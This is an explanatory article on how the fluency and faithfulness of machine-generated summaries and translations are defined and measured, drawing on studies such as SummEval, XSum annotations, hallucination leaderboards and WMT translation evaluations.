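# Fluency and faithfulness in language model output: why readable text can misrepresent its source

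## What fluency and faithfulness are

Fluency and faithfulness are two qualities researchers measure in text that a machine produces from a source text, such as a summary of an article or a translation of a sentence. Fluency is how grammatical and easy to read the output is. Faithfulness is whether the source supports the claims in the output. A language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece, can do well on one and badly on the other.

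A news article reported that the world's oldest person had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday, and gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898. A summarisation system turned this into "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), a paper on checking summaries automatically, gives this as an example of the problem. The sentence's only grammatical fault is "has died", which should be "died". But the date is the woman's birthday, so the summary puts her death 117 years too early. The system took the person, the death and the date from the article but combined them wrongly, and a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the summary with the article.

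### Scoring the two qualities

A judge needs only the output to score fluency. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) sets out a scale from 0 to 4 with a sample sentence for each point. "The results was showing that experiment succeed good" earns a 2, and "The experiment yielded promising results, confirming the effectiveness of our approach" earns a 4, regardless of whether anyone ran an experiment. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output. They instruct it that the Czech for "Prague is the highest mountain in Slovakia" deserves full marks for fluency, although the sentence is false.

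Judging faithfulness requires comparing the text with its source. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a collection of human ratings of news summaries, counts a summary as faithful if it contains only statements that the source entails, meaning that they must be true if the source is. It calls this quality consistency, the usual term in summarisation, while translation researchers call it adequacy or accuracy. A faithful summary can reword the source and include anything that a reader could infer from it.

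Researchers disagree about whether omissions make a text less faithful. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) treats faithfulness as a kind of precision, which depends only on whether the data support what is in the text, and scores coverage of the data separately. Kochelka and colleagues deduct marks for missing facts. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that under the narrower definition, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect faithfulness score, because it never asserts anything unsupported.

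Since the two scores rest on different comparisons, all four combinations can occur.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent** | "the queen's guard was left red-faced after he slipped on a manhole cover" | "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover" |
| **Not fluent** | "the incident was caught on camera camera camera" | "Ferdinand d'Este voiced by Rákosníček" |

The first three examples come from summaries of one story in SummEval, about a Buckingham Palace guard who fell over while a tourist recorded him. Three experts rated each whole summary from 1 to 5. The summary with the incident caught on a manhole cover averaged 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency, while the summary with the stuttering camera averaged 1.7 and 5.0. The last example is from Kochelka and colleagues. In the input, Ferdinand d'Este voiced Rákosníček, a Czech cartoon character, and the model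 produced a fragment with the roles reversed.

Recent models still produce clumsy but faithful text in languages with few speakers. Kochelka and colleagues had nine models turn structured facts into sentences in four languages, and about half of the faithful but disfluent outputs were in Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with around 25,000 speakers. In that language, the largest models kept an average faithfulness of 4.85 out of 5, but their fluency fell to 3.53. These scores are rough, because the automated judge marked fluency about half a point lower than human annotators did, and none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian.

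### Faithful is not the same as true

Factuality is whether the output is true of the world, whatever the source contains. It comes apart from faithfulness in both directions.

If the source is false, a faithful output is false too. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately made such sources by swapping names within a set of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. One record in their scoring instructions lists Hrubý Jeseník, a mountain range, as the river through the town of Havlíčkův Brod, and a sentence that repeats this gets full marks for faithfulness.

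An output can also be true without any support from the source. Another altered record gave Austria's short name as "PIENAP". The small model Tiny Aya ignored this and wrote that Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe. The description is correct, but it got the lowest possible faithfulness score. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes a less contrived case. A BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London never mentioned the year of the election, but the journalist's one-sentence summary gave it as 2016. So did one model's summary, which also got the candidate's name wrong. Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition like "2016" if it is true and improves the summary, though they note that the field had no consensus on this.

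Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally define faithfulness and factual correctness for question answering, where a benchmark compares a model's answer with a short list of reference answers $R$. They treat the answer as a set of separate claims $c$, and write $R \models c$ when the references give enough evidence for a claim and $R \models \neg c$ when they contradict it. An answer is unfaithful if $R \not\models c$ for at least one of its claims. It is factually incorrect only if $R \models \neg c$ for at least one claim, or if it includes a specific claim, such as a name or a date, that is false.

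Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". "Lyon" and "Paris, on the Rhine" fail both tests, while "Paris, on the Seine" fails on faithfulness but passes on correctness. The correctness test still depends on the reference, since contradicting it always counts as an error. That is reasonable for an answer key, but if the source is wrong, as the Hrubý Jeseník record is, the test would mark a model wrong for contradicting it with the truth.

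The popular term "hallucination" covers several kinds of error without distinguishing them. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply it to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or made up without reliable grounds. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, such as putting the Eiffel Tower in London, and faithfulness errors, such as adding unsupported claims to a summary. A reported hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which standard the scorers used.

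### Distorting the source and adding to it

An unfaithful output can distort something in the source, which is an intrinsic error, or add something that the source does not contain, which is an extrinsic error. Giving March 5, 1898 as the date of death is an intrinsic error, because the article gives that date for a different event. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the terms with a passage about the approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 that also mentions trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. A summary that says regulators rejected the Ebola vaccine contains an intrinsic error. Saying that China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials is an extrinsic error, because the passage never mentions China. An extrinsic error can still be factually correct, as the claim about China was.

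Some errors can be classified as either intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on the definition. Kochelka and colleagues gave Llama 4 Scout a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but the model wrote 1620, the real year. Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material came from, which would make this one extrinsic because 1620 was not in the input. Valjakka and colleagues, however, treat contradiction of the source as the standard intrinsic case, and 1620 contradicts the input.

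The more a system rewrites its source, the more room it has for either type of error. An extractive summary copies from its source and an abstractive one rephrases it, with degrees in between. Durmus and colleagues distinguish copying a whole sentence, copying part of one, and deleting words from one, as when "Capybara Joejoe who lives in Las Vegas has almost 60,000 followers on Instagram" becomes "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers". A system that rewrites more heavily combines pieces of several sentences or uses new wording. The sentence about the oldest person combines two source sentences, taking the death from one and the date from the next. Durmus and colleagues cite earlier work in which unfaithful content was especially common in sentences that combined several source sentences.

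### Readability, coherence and naturalness

Several other terms overlap with fluency, and usage varies. *OpeNLGauge*, for instance, combines grammar, naturalness and readability into a single fluency score, but the distinctions between them are still worth keeping.

Readability is how easily a reader understands the text, so it depends on the subject and the reader. The scoring instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tell judges not to mark down a scientific abstract merely because it is dense. An abstract is fluent if its sentences are grammatical and coherent, even though a layperson may not understand it.

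Coherence is about how sentences fit together. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, apply fluency only to individual sentences. They damage one quality of a text at a time to test whether judges can tell which one was damaged. In one summary, Josh wants to buy a tablet, hears Brian's advice on brands and plans to call him about it. To damage coherence, they swap the first and last sentences. Each sentence is still as fluent as before, but the text now begins with Josh planning to call Brian "to talk about it", before any tablet has been mentioned.

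*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) defines naturalness in translation as a property of a system's output as a whole, not of any single sentence. Let $Q_y$ be the distribution of texts that the system produces over many inputs, and $R_y$ the distribution of texts that people originally wrote in the target language. The system is perfectly natural when $Q_y = R_y$, in which case no critic could reliably tell its output from ordinary writing. Perfect naturalness does not make a system useful as a translator, because a system could achieve it by ignoring its input and printing random passages of real English.

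Some authors use "fluency" to mean roughly naturalness. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish novels written in English from novels translated into it, using only the order of the parts of speech. A paragraph's fluency score is one minus the classifier's probability that it was translated. A paragraph in flawless English could score poorly because its sentence structure is typical of translations, so their results provide little direct evidence about grammar or ease of reading.

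### How a language model writes

A language model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the text it has written so far. The system then picks a token, either a highly probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with source $x$ and output tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the score of a whole output is the sum

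$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The source enters every term, and so does the text so far. No term checks whether the finished sentence follows from the source. A system that has already written "has died on" needs something that can come next, and a date fits very well. The opening of the article about the oldest person offers one full date. Nobody traced that particular error, so this is only a plausible account of it, but it shows how a well-formed sentence can come out of the procedure without being a supported one.

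### A gap and a trade-off

Discussions of fluency and faithfulness often confuse a gap between the two with a trade-off. There is a gap if text can be highly fluent and unfaithful at the same time, which a single such summary is enough to show. A trade-off means that raising one quality tends to lower the other, and showing this requires comparing alternatives.

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, take several translations of the same segment, usually a sentence, and compute the correlation between accuracy and fluency across them. A negative correlation means that a translator choosing among those versions has to give up some of one quality to get more of the other. Pooling different segments can hide this tradeoff or even make the correlation positive, for example because a hard sentence lowers both scores for all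 its translations.

Flamich and colleagues give the example of translating the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" into English. "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. This is a trade-off with hardly any gap, because neither version would seriously mislead anyone.

The sentence about the oldest person is the opposite case. "The world's oldest person has died, a few weeks after her 117th birthday" is correct and reads at least as well as what the system wrote, so the error did not make the sentence more fluent. Copied sentences are also usually both fluent and faithful. One of the methods in SummEval takes the first three sentences of the article, and the experts gave it 4.98 out of 5 for consistency and 4.94 for fluency. A copied sentence can still mislead, for example if it starts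 with "he" and the summary doesn't say who that is.

Durmus and colleagues annotated summaries and found a trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness, which is how far a summary departs from the wording of its source. In their data, systems that rewrote more made more errors. This is easy to confuse with a trade-off between faithfulness and fluency, but a summary can be fluent without much rewriting.

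## Summaries graded for readability and for support from the source

Much of the evidence that fluent summaries can be unfaithful comes from people who graded news summaries around 2020. The systems they graded are obsolete, but later benchmarks reuse their grades. Anyone who evaluates a newer model faces the same choices, such as whether graders should see the article from the start and whether they should grade sentences or whole summaries.

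### A decision tree for single sentences

Durmus and colleagues showed crowd workers one summary sentence at a time and asked a fixed sequence of questions:

1. With the article hidden, is the sentence meaningful or nonsensical? A nonsensical sentence goes no further.
2. Is it grammatical, or does it have minor problems that a person could easily correct?
3. With the article on screen, is the sentence faithful to it?
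4. If not, does the sentence add information that is absent from the article, or does it conflict with the article?

One system wrote that "NBA basketball player Odom has been found dead in a helicopter crash" in Nevada. According to the article, his condition was unknown and well-wishers had tweeted their support. The sentence makes sense and is grammatical, so it passes the first two questions, but it fails the third because the article doesn't support it. Durmus and colleagues classify the error as added information, though "found dead" arguably also contradicts "unknown".

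The order of the questions matters because people disagree about whether nonsense is faithful. In a pilot study, workers could not agree on sentences like "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday." If the article reports that Chelsea beat another club 5-3, one worker might call the sentence unfaithful because no such match took place, while another might accept it because only one name is wrong. Asking first whether a sentence makes sense removes such cases before workers judge faithfulness. Because this first question also rules out grammatical sentences like the Chelsea one, its score is only a rough measure of fluency.

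The drawback is that the faithfulness score covers only the sentences that people could understand, so a system that writes a lot of gibberish has its worst output excluded before the check against the source.

The study covered five summarisation systems and two collections of news articles. CNN/DailyMail pairs each article with bullet-point highlights, and XSum pairs each BBC article with its opening sentence. For each of seven combinations of system and collection, the team sampled 1,000 summary sentences with their sources. They excluded sentences that copied all or an unbroken part of a source sentence, because these are nearly always grammatical and faithful. Five annotators judged whether each sentence made sense. The team then sampled 200 sentences that at least four of the five found meaningful, and had annotators check them against the source articles.

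The clearest contrast came from BERTSUM, which is built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. Each score below is the average percentage of annotators who chose "meaningful" or "faithful", and agreement is the average percentage who gave the more common answer.

| BERTSUM trained on | Meaningful | Agreement | Faithful | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 97.5 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
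| XSum | 90.4 | 91.8 | 60.5 | 70.0 |

On XSum, annotators nearly always understood the summary sentence but often found no support for it in the source. On CNN/DailyMail, a system of the same design had almost no gap between readability and support, even with copied sentences left out. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the kind of summary a system learns to write.

The 70% agreement is weaker than it looks because, with five voters and two possible answers, the majority always has at least 60%. If each voter independently had a 60.5% chance of voting "faithful", agreement would average about 70% even if the votes had nothing to do with the particular sentence. The XSum result is decent evidence that annotators doubted many of BERTSUM's sentences, but poor evidence about which sentences were wrong. The high agreement on CNN/DailyMail is no more informative, since agreement cannot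 be lower than 95% when 95% of the votes are "faithful". Durmus and colleagues suggest that people have more trouble catching errors when a summary rewords its source heavily.

### Rating scales and the "according to" test

In SummEval, a collection of ratings by Fabbri and colleagues, annotators saw the article alongside a group of summaries. They applied no filter and gave each whole summary separate scores for consistency, fluency, coherence and relevance (whether it picks out the important content).

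Crowd workers had trouble rating fluency and consistency separately. Experts rated the summary with the incident "caught on a manhole cover" far higher for fluency than for consistency, but crowd workers gave it an average of 3.4 on both. They gave the faithful summary that repeated the word "camera" only 3.2 for consistency, apparently marking it down for its style. Across the collection, the correlation between crowd and expert scores was close to zero. The three experts also disagreed a good deal at first. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round. They could see one another's scores in that round, so some of the rise may come from deference.

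In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) use a two-stage test they call Attributable to Identified Sources. Annotators first read the summary without the article and say whether they can interpret all of its information. If they can, they then read the article and decide whether it supports everything in the summary. They do this by putting "according to the news article" in front of the summary and asking whether the result is accurate. A summary with misleading wording or missing context fails, even if each detail appears in the article.

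Rashkin and colleagues hid the article in the first stage because they found that annotators were otherwise too forgiving. A reader who has just seen the article can work out who "he" is and may not notice that the summary doesn't identify him. The researchers also had annotators judge the summary as a whole, since two supported statements can give a false impression when placed together in the wrong order.

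The Odom sentence would fail all three schemes. In the decision tree it is meaningful, grammatical and unfaithful. On SummEval's scales it should score close to 5 for fluency and very low for consistency. Its relevance score would depend on how much credit a rater gives for naming the right person. In the two-stage test it is interpretable, but the statement "according to the news article, Odom has been found dead" is wrong.

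The evaluations would give different results if the sentence began with "He" instead of the player's name. It would still make sense as English, so it would probably pass the first step of the decision tree and then fail on faithfulness. SummEval's raters would have little reason to lower its fluency score. In the two-stage test, an annotator who could not tell who "he" was would stop at the first stage, so the faithfulness figures would not include the false report of a death.

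The choice of grading scheme can greatly change how good a system appears. All three studies evaluated the pointer-generator, an older system that can copy words directly from the article. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored 70% for faithfulness in Durmus and colleagues' study and 4.65 out of 5 for consistency in SummEval, and Rashkin and colleagues' annotators found 97.8% of its interpretable summaries fully supported. Most of the difference arises because Durmus and colleagues left out sentences that were copies or unbroken pieces of source sentences, which made up about 70% of the system's sentences. If all of those were faithful, its overall score in their study would be about 91%.

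The studies' results also differ on which quality is harder to judge. In Rashkin and colleagues' work on summaries, annotators agreed with each other more about support from the source (alpha 0.69) than about interpretability (0.46). When two of the researchers then rated 50 examples, the annotators matched them fairly well on support (0.61) but no better than chance on interpretability. News highlights are often terse and vague, and the researchers were stricter about that than the annotators were.

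### Marking the unsupported words

Maynez and colleagues took 500 XSum articles, each with summaries from four systems and the journalist's original sentence, and had three trained annotators examine all 2,500 summaries. They asked the annotators to ignore the quality of the writing, mark the exact words that the article did not support, and label each marked stretch as an intrinsic or extrinsic error. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

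Even under that cautious rule, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries were unfaithful, and most of the errors were extrinsic. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful summaries were nevertheless true. For BERTS2S, the best of the four systems, only 7.8% of all summaries were judged unfaithful but true by all three annotators. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic errors were also factually wrong.

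The journalists' sentences did no better on faithfulness, with 76.9% containing something that the rest of the article did not support. XSum uses the opening sentence of each article as its summary. Journalists write that sentence to introduce the story and often include a name or date that the rest of the article never repeats, so the detail has no source once the sentence is removed. Intrinsic errors appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' sentences, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries. Some of the journalists' intrinsic errors were harmless, such as writing "President Obama" when the article mentions both Obama and the presidency without connecting them.

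Reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail have similar problems. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators judged only 54% of the interpretable ones to be fully supported by the article. One unsupported summary said that Blackpool football club were bottom of their division. The article never mentioned this, perhaps because the journalist assumed that sports readers knew. In SummEval, reference summaries from the same collection averaged 4.47 out of 5 for consistency. The two results are compatible, since one unsupported fact fails a summary in a yes-or-no test but may lower its score by only a point or so on a five-point scale.

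These reference summaries show that an error count reveals little about causes. By the overall count, the journalists and the systems were about equally unfaithful, but the journalists were presumably adding things they knew, while the systems were mostly adding things that were false. A system may add an unsupported detail because its training summaries were full of them, because it handled the article badly, or because of how it picks its next word. The marked words look the same in each case, so telling these causes apart takes an experiment that changes one of them. The counts also don't measure how serious an error is, since a summary counts as unfaithful whether it adds a correct but unsupported "2016" or an invented death.

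Grades for whole summaries can also miss errors altogether. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human graders follow that rule, using four collections in which each summary has a single human label. Five language models judged every sentence separately. The study combined each model's judgments by a strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence fails the summary, and by a simple average, then compared both results with the human labels. On two of the collections, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

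Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, but it suggests that error rates based on a single label per summary are often too low, and that marking words or sentences is worth the extra work.

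### Rewording costs faithfulness more than fluency

The contrast between BERTSUM's two scores fits a wider pattern in which summaries that reword their source more tend to contain more errors. Durmus and colleagues measured abstractiveness partly by the share of a summary's three-word sequences that do not occur in its source. In the BERTSUM sentences they checked for faithfulness, that share was 39% on CNN/DailyMail and 98% on XSum. The two collections also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that rewording caused the errors.

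Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, got closer to a controlled test by making the same trained system copy more or less. (By "factuality" they mean agreement with the source, so their measure is one of faithfulness.) Whenever the system copies a fragment $f$ of length $|f|$ from the article, they multiply the probability of the summary by

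$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}.$$

The setting $h$ is the number of consecutive copied tokens at which the probability halves. With $h = 4$, copying eight tokens in a row divides it by 16, so the penalty falls mostly on long copied passages. Replacing $\lambda_h$ with $1/\lambda_h$ rewards copying.

To measure the effect on wording, they compare the summary $y$ with the article $x$:

$$\text{MINT}(x, y) = 1 - \text{hmean}(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4, \text{lcsr}).$$

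Here $p_n$ is the share of the summary's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the article. The term lcsr is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the summary's length. The term hmean is the harmonic mean of the five numbers, so a fully copied summary has a MINT score of 0.

The team applied this to BART, another pretrained system, and collected human judgments on 600 summaries at each setting. With a reward for copying, BART's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles had a MINT score of 10%, and annotators accepted 95% of the sentences they checked. With no reward or penalty, the figures were 18% and 91%. With the strongest penalty, they were 71% and 77%. Since the trained system and the articles stayed the same, this is good evidence that pushing a system to reword its source leads to more errors.

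Models that reword their sources equally can still differ in faithfulness, depending on the collection they were trained on. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a line through the results for each collection and read off the faithfulness at a MINT score of 50%. It was 84% for BART trained on CNN/DailyMail and 57% for BART trained on XSum. XSum's unsupported reference summaries are an obvious possible cause of the gap.

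In one example, a news article said that a giant panda cub had made his debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. Two moderately reworded summaries got this right. The most heavily reworded one said that the cub "was born Wednesday" and that the live-streamed birth lasted five minutes. As with the sentence about the oldest person, the error did not make the text more fluent.

There is also little sign in the broader data that these systems became more fluent by becoming less faithful. In SummEval, systems that used more three-word sequences not found in the source tended to score lower on both consistency (a rank correlation of -0.57) and fluency (-0.35). In Durmus and colleagues' XSum results, BERTSUM and the pointer-generator reworded their sources to almost the same degree, but BERTSUM scored higher on both meaningfulness (90 against 66) and faithfulness (61 against 40).

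Newer models follow the same pattern. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of small language models, before any extra training in summarisation. From the smallest model to the largest, fluency as scored by an LLM judge rose from 3.92 to 4.73, and the faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.95.

These comparisons are all between systems, and a stronger system is likely to be better at everything, so they don't show whether a writer choosing between two summaries of the same article would sometimes have to give up one quality for the other. Dreyer and colleagues described BART's summaries as fluent but never scored their fluency. They did ask people to compare the coherence and informativeness of summaries written with and without a moderate penalty for copying. People preferred the penalised summaries on CNN/DailyMail and the unpenalised ones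 on XSum.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Error rates from 2020 are weak evidence about current models, and rates from different studies are hard to compare even for a single system. Durmus and colleagues' annotators gave BERTSUM a faithfulness score of 60.5% on XSum, while Dreyer and colleagues' annotators accepted only 36.8% of its summaries as faithful. The second group had to pass a qualification test that 85% of applicants failed.

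*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) puts several collections with human-marked errors into one format, which allows a rough comparison of older and newer models. In the summaries from Maynez and colleagues' study, annotators had marked an average of 46.6% of the words as unsupported. The figure was 15.4% in FaithBench, a 2025 collection of summaries by ten large language models, and 3.0% in the summaries of RAGTruth, from 2024. Newer models very probably do make fewer errors, but the improvement is smaller than these figures suggest. The older summaries average 20 words and imitate XSum's unsupported opening lines, while the newer ones average over 100 words. Huang and Lane also warn that the annotation guidelines differed. The choice of models, texts and guidelines can matter a great deal, since even the two newer collections differ fivefold.

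The most widely cited figures for more recent models come from automatic grading. The software company Vectara has language models summarise a fixed, private set of articles, and a detector program estimates the share of summaries that contain unsupported claims. An August 2025 copy of Vectara's leaderboard, hosted by Ecosyste.ms, lists rates of 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Vectara later switched to a harder set of documents. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports that the rates on that set in March 2026 were 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

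The harder documents explain the higher error rate much better than a decline in the models, since newer models are unlikely to have become more than ten times worse in seven months. Neither 1% nor 10% is therefore the error rate of current models in general. Good models of this period seem to have made detectable errors rarely on easy articles and in about one summary in ten on difficult ones.

A leaderboard can count only the errors its detector catches. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from researchers at Vectara, cites the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for building a new one, an LLM judge that works from human-marked examples of errors. Results also depend on whether sentences or whole summaries are scored. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash,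 scores each summary by the share of its sentences that a small classifier labels as supported. A summary with nine sound sentences and one invented side effect scores 0.9 under that method, while a leaderboard that counts whole summaries would record a failure if its detector caught the error.

Some unfaithful summaries contain no invented fact at all. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined whether summaries make scientific findings sound broader than the original text did. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and looked for three kinds of broadening:

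- A result about particular participants becomes a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A finding becomes advice, as when "OCD patients benefit from CBT" turns into a recommendation to use CBT.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion of one of these kinds. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did after a plain request, and 80 did when the request asked it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models that received both kinds of request, asking for accuracy also made broad conclusions more likely. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness in word choice, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

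Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source but did not ask whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so these rates do not measure how often the summaries were false. Some readers would see a change of tense as ordinary paraphrase, and the researchers note that general statements can make complex findings easier to understand. Stricter readers would object that "reduced symptoms in this sample" does not entail "reduces symptoms", a difference that can affect how a doctor treats a patient.

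Expert human writers mostly avoided the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. The models also differed widely. Compared with the original abstracts, broad conclusions were 69 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B, but for the Claude models the difference ranged from -1 to 20 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but the low figures for Claude show that even then a language model could summarise research without often broadening its conclusions.

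## Translations graded for fluency and for accuracy

Translation researchers call faithfulness "adequacy" or "accuracy", and they scored it separately from fluency long before anyone graded machine-written summaries. In the late 2000s the main evaluations merged the two scores, partly because annotators seemed unable to judge them separately. Some later evaluations split them again, but the largest one still relies mostly on a single score.

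### The early scales

The ALPAC report, which a committee wrote for the US government in 1966, included an experiment on English translations of Russian scientific texts. Raters scored each sentence for intelligibility from 1 to 9 without seeing the original. To score fidelity, they read the translation first and then the original, or a careful human translation of it if they knew no Russian. They then judged how much new information they got from the second text, and a large amount meant that the translation had lost a lot. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each sentence, intelligibility and fidelity correlated strongly.

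In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, compared translation systems using scales closer to the modern ones. For adequacy, English speakers compared a system's output with a professional translation and rated from 1 to 5 how much of the information it conveyed. For fluency, they rated from 1 to 5 how well each sentence read, with nothing to compare it to. Neither task required knowing the source language.

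WMT, the field's yearly comparison of translation systems, also used two five-point scales in 2006 and 2007. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, give the wording for translations into English:

| Score | Adequacy: how much of the reference translation's meaning is present | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
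| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

The 2007 evaluation included a German question about whether the US could sustain its occupation of Iraq if it could not provide the population with food, health care and other basic services. One system's translation began "Can the US their occupation sustained if it to the Iraqi people not food" and ended "can offer?" Another began "The US can maintain its occupation, if they cannot offer the Iraqi people food" and also ended with a question mark. The first preserves the meaning of the question despite its terrible grammar. The second is easy to read, but it turns a sceptical question into something close to a claim that the occupation can continue.

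The adequacy scale handles this kind of error poorly because judges rate how much of the meaning is present. The smooth translation contains almost every piece of the original, so a judge could reasonably choose "Most".

### Why WMT gave up the separate scores

More than 100 people made over 81,000 judgments for the 2007 evaluation, which covered translation between English and four other European languages. Callison-Burch and colleagues gave some items to several judges and measured agreement with the statistic kappa,

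$$K = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is how often two judges gave the same answer and $P(E)$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Two judges gave the same fluency score 40% of the time and the same adequacy score 38% of the time. With chance set at 20%, because there were five possible scores, kappa was only 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy.

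Judges had no instructions on how many grammatical mistakes separate a 3 from a 4, or on how to quantify meaning, so many made up their own rules. Exact agreement is also a strict measure, since it counts a 3 and a 4 as a disagreement, but that explains only a little of the problem. When the researchers used the scores only to rank pairs of translations, allowing ties, kappa rose to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy. Judges weren't very consistent with themselves either. When they scored the same item twice, kappa was 0.54 for fluency and 0.47 for adequacy.

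The systems also ranked in nearly the same order on both scales. In twelve comparisons of five to eight systems each, the rank correlation between adequacy and fluency ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that people have trouble separating the two qualities and that the distinction "might be false".

This result has two possible explanations. Fluency and adequacy may actually go together, because a system that handles both languages better makes fewer mistakes of every kind, and a hard sentence leads to errors in both grammar and meaning. A single score would then lose little. Or judges may let fluency influence their adequacy scores, giving a smooth sentence credit for accuracy without checking it closely. If so, the adequacy scores were already too high for fluent mistranslations, and merging them with fluency scores would make those errors even harder to find.

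The 2007 data can't settle the matter. The same judge gave both scores together, with the source and a reference translation on screen, so either impression could have influenced the other. The lowest scores are also linked by definition, since an "incomprehensible" sentence can hardly convey much meaning. Untrained raters do seem to let one impression affect the other, as when SummEval crowd workers marked down a faithful summary for its style. Lim and colleagues also warn that pooling different segments can hide a trade-off between fluency and accuracy.

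The rank correlation can also be high when fluency and accuracy differ widely, because if every system produced fluent but inaccurate translations, the systems could still come in the same order on both scales. Saarland University's system took part in ten of the twelve comparisons and came last on both scales in nine of them, which raises the correlation. Yet its fluency score was higher than its adequacy score in all ten, and no other system that entered as many comparisons showed such a consistent difference. The margins were small, but the judges seem to have noticed that its translations were more fluent than accurate.

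### Ranking and single scores

Callison-Burch and colleagues also asked judges to rank up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst. Kappa was 0.37. Ranking took 20 seconds per sentence, compared with 26 for the two scores. They recommended replacing the scales with ranking, and WMT used rankings for its main results until 2016.

Ranking leaves each judge to decide what "best" means. One judge might put the ungrammatical question about Iraq last and another the misleading claim, and neither ranking would record why. Rankings also can't show whether the top translation is any good, since the best of five bad translations still comes first.

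WMT next adopted direct assessment, in which annotators give each translation a score from 0 to 100. In 2016 it tried scoring adequacy and fluency separately again, but the version it used in 2022 and 2023 combined meaning and grammar in one overall score, with more emphasis on meaning. Lim and colleagues criticise this merger and propose adding separate accuracy and fluency scores to direct assessment.

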